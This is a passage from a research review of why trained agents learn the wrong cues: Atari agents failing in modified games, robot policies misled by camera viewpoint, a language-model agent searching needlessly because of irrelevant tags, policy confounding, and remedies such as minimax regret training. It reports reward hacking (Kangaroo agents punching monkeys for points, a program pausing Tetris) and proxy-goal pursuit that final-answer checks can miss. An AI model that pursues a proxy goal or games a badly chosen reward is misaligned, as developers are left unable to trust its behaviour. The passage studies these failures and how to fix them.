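| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all blocks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road. With all the traffic stopped, DQN agents typically failed to get across even once, while IMPALA agents did slightly better than with moving traffic. In another version, where the cars stopped at the edge, the IMPALA agents' score fell to 11 and the PPO agents' score rose to 39. No agent in the table had mastered crossing a road of stationary cars in general.

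The researchers recruited people online to check that the modified games were easier. They report 128 participants in one passage and 134 in another. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes, then played a modified version for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in the modified versions of 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the modification added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

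IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its score in 10 of the same 15 games, and the other types lost more. The comparison slightly favors people, because they played the modified version last and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed.

Reliance on a spurious feature is only one of several causes of the drops. The clearest exception is Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues had already found that punching monkeys earns more points, so agents stay on the bottom floor and punch. Removing the monkeys removes that source of points, so the near-zero scores reflect a badly chosen reward, as with the program that paused Tetris. In Boxing, the agents had presumably learned to recognise their boxer by its shade, which was a perfectly reliable cue until the shade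 was changed. Researchers know which cue the agents used in only a few games, such as Pong.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the full picture. The agents that used decision trees, the design from the Pong study, lost about 20% overall and less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based agents. One that was shown objects only as plain patches scored 96 in Boxing whether its boxer was red or not.

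Part of this advantage comes from decisions people made before training. In the Pong study, the program read the objects' positions from the game's memory, and the developers could keep the agent from relying on colour by removing it from the inputs. Such filtering doesn't remove changes to how a game works, which still caused large drops in performance for most of the object-based agents.

### Robots that follow the camera

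Developers of general-purpose robots train a single network, called a generalist policy, to carry out many written instructions. The network receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs movements. These policies usually learn by imitation, in which training adjusts the network until its movements match those in recorded demonstrations. Because there is no reward, they are more like image classifiers than like the agents that played Pong. Imitation can also lead to causal confusion, in which a policy bases its actions on a side effect of the demonstrator's actions instead of their cause.

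Xing, Luo and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million demonstrations (*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, 2025). In a simulation, they told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three instead tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another part, presumably because the scene looked more like the demonstrations with the can.

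In an experiment with a real robot arm, the misleading cue was the camera's viewpoint. Researchers fine-tuned a policy, π₀, on two sets of demonstrations. One set showed the robot carrying out one instruction, filmed from viewpoint A, and the other showed it carrying out a different instruction, filmed from viewpoint B. When π₀ then received the second instruction with the view from A, it carried out the first. It had learned to choose its task by the viewpoint, even though it had already trained on large collections of robot data.

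Xing and colleagues trace the problem to how robotics researchers collect data. They analysed 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of many smaller datasets recorded separately with different robots, rooms and cameras. They found little variety within each dataset and hardly any overlap between them. The room alone can therefore identify the dataset, which narrows down the task. Similarly, networks trained to detect pneumonia could use the hospital a chest X-ray came from as a clue to the diagnosis.

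The researchers measured the link between task u and viewpoint v on a scale from 0, where they are unrelated, to 1, where each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, it is

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

C measures the variety within the two datasets. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the viewpoints in each dataset. With n equally common options, the entropy is log₂ n. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four tasks and four viewpoints in each, freely combined within the dataset, every entropy is 2, C is 8 and the link drops to a third. Some link remains because knowing the viewpoint still narrows the eight possible tasks to four.

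Simulations supported this account. More variety within datasets and more similarity between them generally made policies less dependent on the viewpoint. But extra variety reduced performance when it introduced a new correlation. One policy's success rate in unfamiliar combinations fell to zero when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own.

To break the link in the real experiment, the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints. Alternatively, they used an image generator to show each existing demonstration from the other viewpoint. People scored how much the robot still followed the misleading viewpoint, with 0 meaning not at all.

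| Training data | Reliance on viewpoint | Success in new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sets | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0.00 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object helped, even though its demonstrations never showed either of the original two tasks from the other's viewpoint. Each viewpoint now appeared with two instructions, so the policy could no longer infer the task from the viewpoint alone.

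These experiments show that viewpoint can override an instruction when the two are strongly correlated. Xing and colleagues say they have not identified which cues mislead policies trained on the full collection. Background, texture and viewpoint are candidates, and they usually change together from one laboratory to another.

### A tag that triggers a web search

Language models can also act as agents by writing commands that run a web search or a computer program and then reading the result. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach such an agent to choose a tool for the wrong reason.

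Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In separate training runs, the researchers added one of three cues to every factual question: the source label "WEB_INDEX_742", the tag "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the answer between markers. None of these cues affects whether a question requires a search.

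After training, the agent received maths problems with and without the cue. The problems were otherwise identical, so any difference in how often it searched must come from the cue. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level problems.

| Cue | DeepMath: search rate without → with cue | GSM8K: search rate without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
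| Reference tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Answer format | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

The largest increase in search rate was 39.2 percentage points, for the web index label on GSM8K. In agents trained without any cue, adding one at test time raised the rate by at most 1.8 points.

A developer who checks only final answers could easily miss these needless searches. With the web index label, the agent searched on about 40% of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. It could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. The answer format caused fewer searches on GSM8K but a larger loss of accuracy, from 93.4% to 81.6%, so needless searches can't be the only way a cue affects the answers.

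The outcome was different when Yang and colleagues reversed the experiment, adding cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems in training. Agents trained with these cues did not make clearly more needless Python calls on factual questions than agents trained without cues. The researchers' explanation is that the agent had learned to use search well but had not learned to improve its maths with Python. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between about 45% and 50%.

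The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers attached the programming cues to factual questions, needless searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points. Search-related cues attached to maths problems had no clear effect on Python use. A strong shortcut seems to need both a tool that the agent uses well and a cue that already suggests that tool. The model had probably read many texts that mention references and web indexes near searches, which would make the link easy to learn.

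The evidence about skill is limited because the experiment compared only one well-learned tool with one poorly learned tool, and search and Python differ in other ways. The experiment also used only one small model and one random seed for each training run.

They then varied how reliably the answer format went with factual questions. The increase in searches on DeepMath was 21.7 points when the link was perfect, 12.1 at 90% and 11.7 at 80%, but it disappeared at 70%. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in only 2% of levels helped considerably. The reward may explain the difference. An agent loses reward when it runs past a moved coin, but not when it searches needlessly on a maths problem and still answers correctly, so these exceptions to the correlation give it little reason to abandon the shortcut.

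Yang and colleagues removed the effect by making needless searches costly. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and every unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5:

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

A correct answer earned 0.5 instead of 1 after one needless search, and nothing after two. With this penalty, the cues raised the search rate on maths problems by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on GSM8K problems with the web index label rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. These accuracy figures cover only maths, where searching is unnecessary, so they don't show whether the penalty also discouraged searches that factual questions required.

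## How can an agent's own behaviour create a spurious correlation?

An agent that always solves a task the same way stops seeing what happens when it acts differently. Features that merely accompany its routine then predict reward perfectly, and the agent can come to rely on them. An ordinary image classifier can't cause this problem for itself, because its training images are fixed. The CoinRun levels contained their correlation by design, but an agent's policy can also create one that nobody designed. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) named this effect policy confounding.

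### The Frozen T-Maze

In one experiment, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the left-hand end of a small maze, then walks to the right, where there is a green exit and a purple exit. It receives a reward of 1 for taking the exit that matches the signal, -1 for taking the other exit, and -0.1 for each step. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its network receives the last ten observations, so on the shortest route the signal is still in the network's input when the agent reaches the exit.

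At first the agent wanders, so it can be anywhere in the maze after either signal and needs the signal to choose an exit. Later it settles on the top route after green and the bottom route after purple, and its location is then enough to identify the right exit.

Suppose that both signals are equally common and that the agent gradually settles into this habit. A thousand episodes at each stage would look like this:

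| Signal and route | Wandering | Habit followed 95% of the time | Habit always followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, top | 250 | 475 | 500 |
| Green, bottom | 250 | 25 | 0 |
| Purple, bottom | 250 | 475 | 500 |
| Purple, top | 250 | 25 | 0 |

The middle column has the same numbers as the invented dataset of cows and camels. The exceptions then disappear because the agent no longer produces them. The reward doesn't require this habit, since other routes are equally short. If the routes for the two signals overlapped, the agent would have to keep using the signal.

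To test the agents, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made an agent slide from the top route to the bottom one or from bottom to top. An agent that had seen green and slid to the bottom tended to carry on to the purple exit. The agents were trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm. Their scores on the ice first rose along with their scores in the normal maze, then fell as the agents settled on fixed routes. So they had learned to cope with the ice without training on it, then lost that ability through further training.

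The researchers also swapped the signal in the input and measured how much the network's choice of action changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect near the exit. After 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start.

Once the routes are fixed, the agent loses no reward by ignoring the signal, and neural networks tend to lose abilities they no longer need during training. An agent that stored a separate entry for every state in a table wouldn't have this problem, because training on one state wouldn't change the entries for the others.

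### Observing and intervening

The formal definition of policy confounding uses the do-operator, a tool from the theory of causation. It distinguishes observing that something is the case from making it the case. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent's network uses, such as the location alone. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

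The left side is the reward in situations the agent reaches by following its policy. The right side is the reward when an outside intervention sets Φ(s) to the same value, while everything Φ leaves out can take any possible value. A policy also confounds Φ if the probabilities of what happens next differ between these two cases, even when the rewards are equal.

In the maze, a trained agent at the green exit always receives +1, because it only goes there after a green signal. If someone places the agent there instead, the reward is +1 or −1, depending on the signal. This difference means that the policy confounds a representation containing only the location, but not one that also contains the signal. The agent has all the information it needs, and the problem arises only because its network stops using the signal.

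The same thing can happen in a task that doesn't require memory. In another maze, Diversion, the agent sees its row and column but always walks along the top row, so it learns to ignore which row it is in. When a barrier forces it into the bottom row, it fails. A policy can also make an irrelevant feature useful. Suau and colleagues give the clock in Sonic as an earlier example.

### An unfamiliar route or a changed environment

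Suppose a robot has learned to fetch coffee from one room and photocopies from another. It could reach the coffee machine through the printer room, but it always takes a shorter corridor. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy. Suau and colleagues call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation. The robot could have taken that route during training but never did, so it learned to associate being in the printer room with someone wanting copies.

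A wet floor or a request for a glass of water would be a different kind of test, because the robot would face conditions or rewards that didn't exist in training. The boundary is somewhat blurred, since a blocked corridor and a patch of ice also change the environment, but they only push the agent into situations it could have reached before.

The T-Maze agent could have collected the missing examples itself by varying its routes, but a CoinRun agent could not, because the coin was at the end of every training level.

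### The key and the door

PPO normally trains on the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value expected in that situation. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) argues that training on the advantage can reduce policy confounding.

The main example is Key2Door, a corridor with locations numbered 0 to 6, a key at the left-hand end and a door at the right-hand end. The agent starts at location 2 and sees its location and whether it has the key. It gets a reward of 1 for opening the door with the key, 0 for reaching the door without the key, and −0.01 for each step. An efficient agent goes left for the key, then right to the door, so it visits locations 3 to 6 only when it has the key. It can therefore learn to move right at location 6 without checking whether it has the key. In the test, it starts at location 6 without the key and, if it has learned this habit, moves right to the door.

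PPO and other policy-gradient methods need a measure of how good each action was. One such measure is the Q-value, Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The advantage subtracts V, the average value of all the situations that look the same to the network:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Suau proves that this equals

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

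P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of this state and action among all the cases that the network represents in the same way, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other cases. The first factor gets smaller as a case becomes more common.

The table shows the advantage of moving right at location 6 for a network that uses only the location. The Q-value of this move is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

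| Probability of choosing the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, the agent has the key in 83.2% of visits and moves right in half of those, so this case makes up 41.6% of the total. The average Q-value of the other cases is 0.477. The advantage is therefore (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477), or 0.305.

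With Q-values, every successful move to the right has a weight of 1 and strengthens the habit of moving right, while a move to the right without the key has a weight of 0 and so does nothing to weaken the habit. With advantages, a skilled agent's routine successes hardly change the network, and a rare mistaken move to the right has a weight close to -1, which weakens the habit.

How often a case occurs explains only part of this effect. Between the first and last rows, the first factor in the formula falls to about a sixth of its original size, but the advantage with the key falls to about a fiftieth. Most of the remaining decline occurs because moving left with the key is a much smaller mistake for a skilled agent, which will turn round at the next step.

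### Why the size of a batch matters

Subtracting V doesn't change the average update over unlimited samples, but it matters because training uses small batches. Suppose an agent that moves right 90% of the time visits location 6 ten times with the key. There is a 35% chance that it moves right every time. If it does, with Q-values each sample pushes the agent towards moving right with a weight of 1, and the batch contains no moves to the left, which would each have a weight of 0.95, to offset this. The agent then moves left even less often, which makes the next batch more one-sided. With advantages, each sample has a weight of only 0.006.

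Larger batches are more likely to include the unusual cases. When Suau trained agents on Q-values, larger batches improved test performance in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze, possibly because even a very large batch can't contain a route that the agent never takes.

In all three mazes, PPO agents trained on Q-values did well in the normal version and badly in the altered one, while agents trained on advantages did well in both. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, gave similar results. The agents trained on advantages also kept using the key and the signal to choose their actions.

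In the T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages kept taking varied routes, while the agents trained on Q-values settled on one route per signal. Training on advantages may therefore help partly because it keeps the agent's behaviour, and so its training data, varied.

The PPO agents in the earlier experiments failed even though PPO uses advantages by default. Suau suspects the cause is a common setting that rescales the advantages in every batch to a standard size, which would make tiny advantages large again. In Key2Door, agents trained with this setting did badly in the test, and agents trained without it did well.

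These experiments were very small, with each result averaged over ten runs that each took less than five minutes on a laptop. Suau and colleagues had designed the mazes to produce policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. The formula assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from the returns of real episodes. If a network estimated the Q-values from the location alone, they would be confounded too.

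### Data from other policies

An agent can also learn from data that its current policy would no longer produce. DQN, another standard algorithm, stores past experience in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. Suau and colleagues found that DQN agents with a 100,000-step buffer still chose the correct exit on the ice long after they had settled on a route. With a 10,000-step buffer, the agents' performance on the ice declined because the buffer no longer contained their early wandering.

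Random actions can have a similar effect. When the researchers replaced 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones, its performance on the ice no longer declined. The same change didn't help in Key2Door, probably because a few random steps rarely take an agent all the way to the door without the key.

Another option is a simple method described in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023), in which an agent starts some of its training episodes from states that other trained agents have reached.

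But data collected by another policy can also create a spurious correlation. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) give an example in which an agent moves up or down twice and earns 1 if it makes the same move both times. An agent that remembers its first move always repeats it, so it always earns 1. A second agent that learns from this data but sees only the second step will conclude that either move always earns 1. In Atari experiments with settings chosen to enlarge the effect, the overall score changed by about 10% when the policy that collected the data could remember more than the learner saw in training.

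### Drones that memorise a track

Some evidence from more realistic tasks suggests that narrow experience leads to narrow skills. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, studied simulated racing drones that had each trained on a single track. When they added a gate on the path that one drone already flew, the drone passed through it and then crashed. Another drone turned the wrong way at the first gate of an unfamiliar track because its own track had required that turn. These drones had a 0% success rate on new tracks.

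The drone experiment is weaker evidence for policy confounding than the ice in the T-Maze. The drone's input includes the positions of the next two gates, so an extra gate gives it observations it could never have had on the original track.

### The brake light

In imitation learning, the demonstrator's behaviour creates the correlations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car that learns from a human driver. The camera shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, and a network can learn to brake when the light is on. Once the network is driving, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car may never start braking for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road and drives better.

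This is causal confusion, since the light is an effect of braking, not its cause. Seeing the light on is strong evidence that the driver is braking, but switching it on by hand, which is the kind of intervention the do-operator represents, would not make the driver brake. In the T-Maze, the agent's own habit creates the correlation and the ice breaks it, whereas in the car the correlation comes from the human driver and breaks when the network takes over.

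To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks, including three Atari games, and the agents performed worse. In Pong, the agents predicted the demonstrator's moves better in recordings not used for training but scored lower when they played. The researchers also cite an earlier driving experiment in which a network that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

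One remedy was to train a single network that could work with any combination of its inputs hidden, then try different combinations and keep the one that earned the most reward. In two simple control tasks, a few tens of episodes were enough to find the right inputs.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that the problem is causal. They point out that the network can observe all the relevant variables in these experiments, so plain imitation would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to match the demonstrator. They attribute the failure to limited data or an inadequate model, made worse by feedback. After a car brakes by mistake, its network receives that braking as input, which leads it to brake again. If a network makes a mistake in a share ε of situations, the number of mistakes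 over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε, compared with Tε if mistakes had no further consequences. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

The brake light example partly supports their view. Each time the driver brakes, the light is still off for a moment after the decision to brake. These moments are exceptions to the correlation, like the cows on sand, and more recordings would contain more of them. But more data wouldn't help a T-Maze agent with completely fixed routes, because it would never produce an exception, however long it trained.

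Causal confusion still affects robots. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot models that had learned to pack a burger and then fries. In the demonstrations, a single remaining burger meant that the first step was done. When a test began with only one burger, the models went straight to the fries.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found another case when they added a small network to correct a robot's movements. The network learned from the difference between a human operator's action and the robot's planned action. If it also receives the planned action as an input, it can cancel the plan, and then has to learn the whole movement from a handful of corrections. Removing that input solved the problem. Other cases have needed different solutions, and Guo and colleagues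 note that nobody has shown that a fix for one kind of causal confusion also works for another, except asking an expert for the right action while the robot is working, which is expensive.

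## Which training methods keep agents from learning the wrong cue?

The most reliable remedy is to include enough training levels in which following the wrong cue earns the agent less reward. If such levels are rare, a training method that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could earn can make a few of them much more effective. If there are none, the agent can ask an expert for help or identify several goals that fit its training, but both approaches have had only modest success in tests.

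Developers have simpler options when they already know the cue than when nobody has noticed it. They can remove it from the agent's input, as with the game-playing agents that receive a list of objects, or penalize the agent for following it, as with needless web searches. Training on advantages also helped in small mazes where the agent's own habits had created the correlation.

### Variety that separates the goals

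Developers usually try to prevent failures in new situations by varying the training levels. The standard method, domain randomisation, uses a program to generate each level at random. But the CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 different levels and still learned to run right, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. More levels of the same kind would not have helped. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

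Agents need distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less than pursuing the intended one. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied how many distinguishing levels an agent needs, and whether a different training method could work with fewer.

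A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. For example, if a mouse's intended goal is to find cheese, its proxy goal is to reach the corner of the maze, and the cheese is in that corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can go straight to the corner, stay there and earn nothing.

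### How a good average hides the wrong goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the average return over the training levels. Suppose that 1% of those levels are distinguishing and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is optimal in the other 99%. Even if it gets a return of 0 in the distinguishing levels, where the best policy might get 1, its average return is at most 0.01 below the optimum. Training never finds the exact optimum, so training that stops within 0.01 of it may produce this policy.

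The first theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalises this calculation. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share once the agent is in use, and ε the distance from the optimum at which training may stop. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy perfectly and satisfies both of these conditions:

V_train(π) ≥ max V_train − ε

V_use(π) < max V_use − βC

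V is the average return for the intended goal, and "max" refers to the best policy. If 90% of the levels in use are distinguishing and C is 0.5, a policy that lost at most 0.01 in training now loses more than 0.45.

The theorem proves only that training can accept such a policy. The policy that training finds also depends on what the network learns easily.

### Training on the worst shortfall

Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

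G(π; θ) = max V(θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level. The table shows the regret of a mouse that always goes to the corner, ignoring the small penalty for longer routes.

| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax regret training adds an adversary, a program that selects training levels where the agent's regret is high. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps selecting levels with the cheese away from the corner. The mouse's average regret was only 0.01 when these levels made up 1% of training, but it rises to 1 when the adversary selects nothing else. Training that must get within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret can no longer end with this policy.

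The second theorem turns this into a guarantee. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, then for any mix of levels in use,

V_use(π) ≥ max V_use − ε

The adversary could have selected the same mix of levels that the agent encounters in deployment, so the agent's regret on that mix can't exceed its worst-case regret. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle play every level optimally, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An approximate minimax regret policy, whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum, therefore loses at most ε on any mix. Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible mix must be an approximate minimax regret policy.

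The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything. Suppose two levels look identical but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and a wrong turn earns nothing. The agent's best strategy against an adversary is to choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5. Training then gives the agent no incentive to reduce regret below 0.5 in other levels, even if it could play those perfectly.

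The adversary also has to look for high regret, not just low return. If it selects the levels with the lowest return, much as group distributionally robust optimisation concentrates on the group with the highest loss, it can't tell a mouse that ignores the cheese from one that can't reach it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting for low return, about 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The agents didn't even learn to handle levels with the cheese in the corner.

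### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze, each 13 by 13 squares. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and trained some agents with none. The last column shows roughly what share an agent needed to learn the intended goal when training sampled levels at random.

| Maze | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
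| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random place | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents kept their skills but pursued the proxy goal. The 10% figure shows that the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule.

The researchers compared random sampling with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay (PLR) stores up to 4,096 levels. It regularly samples new ones, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest regret for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

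Both methods mostly worked as the theory predicts. They selected distinguishing levels more often than those levels occurred in the original mix, and agents learned the intended goal when such levels made up a smaller share of that mix. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded with a 1% share. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, including 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

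When no levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy goal, these methods had none to select. ACCEL still succeeded when its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. The developer doesn't need to know the proxy goal for this to work, but the editing program must be able to change the features that separate the two goals, and the reward must still be correct in the levels it creates.

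Longer training on random samples was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained on random samples with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped following the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million. For the same number of steps, regret-based training took about twice as long, 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese mazes, because it also evaluated levels it might not use. Including distinguishing levels from the start may also work better than adding them at the end, since Brown and Young found that goals learned early can persist through later training.

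The proxy's visibility also mattered. The agents received each maze as a stack of grids, and in the main Cheese on a Dish experiment six grids marked the dish but only one marked the cheese. When only one grid marked the dish, even training on randomly sampled levels was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Adding more grids for the dish made this training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

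When the researchers put the cheese on each free square of one maze in turn, some mice trained with the regret-based methods still failed to collect it from certain squares.

### When the adversary misjudges regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is often unknown, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a practical estimate, the agent's highest return so far in a level minus its latest average. In Keys and Chests, this estimate misdirected the adversary, and ACCEL did worse than both random sampling and the less flexible PLR.

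Suppose the best possible return in a level is 2.8, but the agent has never earned more than 1.9 because it wastes time collecting spare keys. If it earns 1.9 again, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is 0.9. The adversary then discards a level that could have corrected the agent. The researchers think this happened often in the distinguishing levels because they had few chests, so the agent was unlikely to earn a high return by luck.

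The same method worked when regret was calculated exactly. But that meant comparing, for every level, 21,600 possible orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests, and few practical tasks are small enough for that. The theorem guarantees a good result with an ideal adversary, but a real one may miss the levels where the agent is failing.

### Asking an expert

If developers can't find or create distinguishing levels before deploying an agent, the agent could ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. Trinh and Nguyen tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent in the usual way, with the coin always at the end of the level, and another with the coin in random places. The second agent served as the expert and chose the action whenever the first one asked for help. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared methods under which the agent asked equally often.

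Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. One asked whenever the probability of the agent's preferred action fell below a threshold. All five did better than the agent without help, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent rarely asked when it came across the coin, and usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

The researchers then tried a program that flags observations unlike those in training. It worked better with the agent's internal representation of the screen than with the raw picture, possibly because a coin covers so few pixels. But asking the expert for help at random moments worked about as well as this method and clearly better than the five methods based on uncertainty. Random requests brought in the expert early in the level, when the agent could still easily reach the coin.

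To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and Nguyen trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. Both far outperformed the other methods. The controller given the screen image called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay. This indicated that the agent did not encode the coin, so it could hardly detect that the coin was in an unusual place.

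In a follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments and penalised the agent for using the expert. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random was again among the strongest. In ten environments, a controller trained under the test conditions did substantially better than the methods without that training. The example tests in the paper changed the difficulty of the game, the size of a maze or the colours of blocks, so they mainly measure whether an agent detects when it lacks skill, not whether it detects that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

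*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical guarantee for agents that ask for help when some mistakes can't be undone. If one door leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, an agent that tries the wrong door can't go back, but a mentor can show it which one to take. The paper proves that an agent can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, provided that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

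The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The bound on the total shortfall compared with the mentor grows with the number of steps T as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, halving the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps. With ten, it takes about four million times as many. The agent also needs a suitable measure of similarity. If it compared CoinRun levels using an internal representation without the coin, a level with the coin in the middle could look entirely familiar.

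Language-model agents also have trouble asking for missing information, but training can help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured essential details in 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.7% of the time with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. The researchers also trained a smaller model with a reward for finding the gaps without asking irrelevant questions. It completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks. The agents in this study lacked information but had not necessarily learned a wrong goal. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

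### Working out several possible goals

An agent could also learn several goals that fit its training and then find out which one its designers meant. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in *CoinRun* with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, which has a commercial interest in the result.

An agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each without any reward. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person can choose between them by looking at two pictures, each of a situation that one function scores highly. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function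 as its reward. A "prudent" version had no person to choose and pursued the average of both functions.

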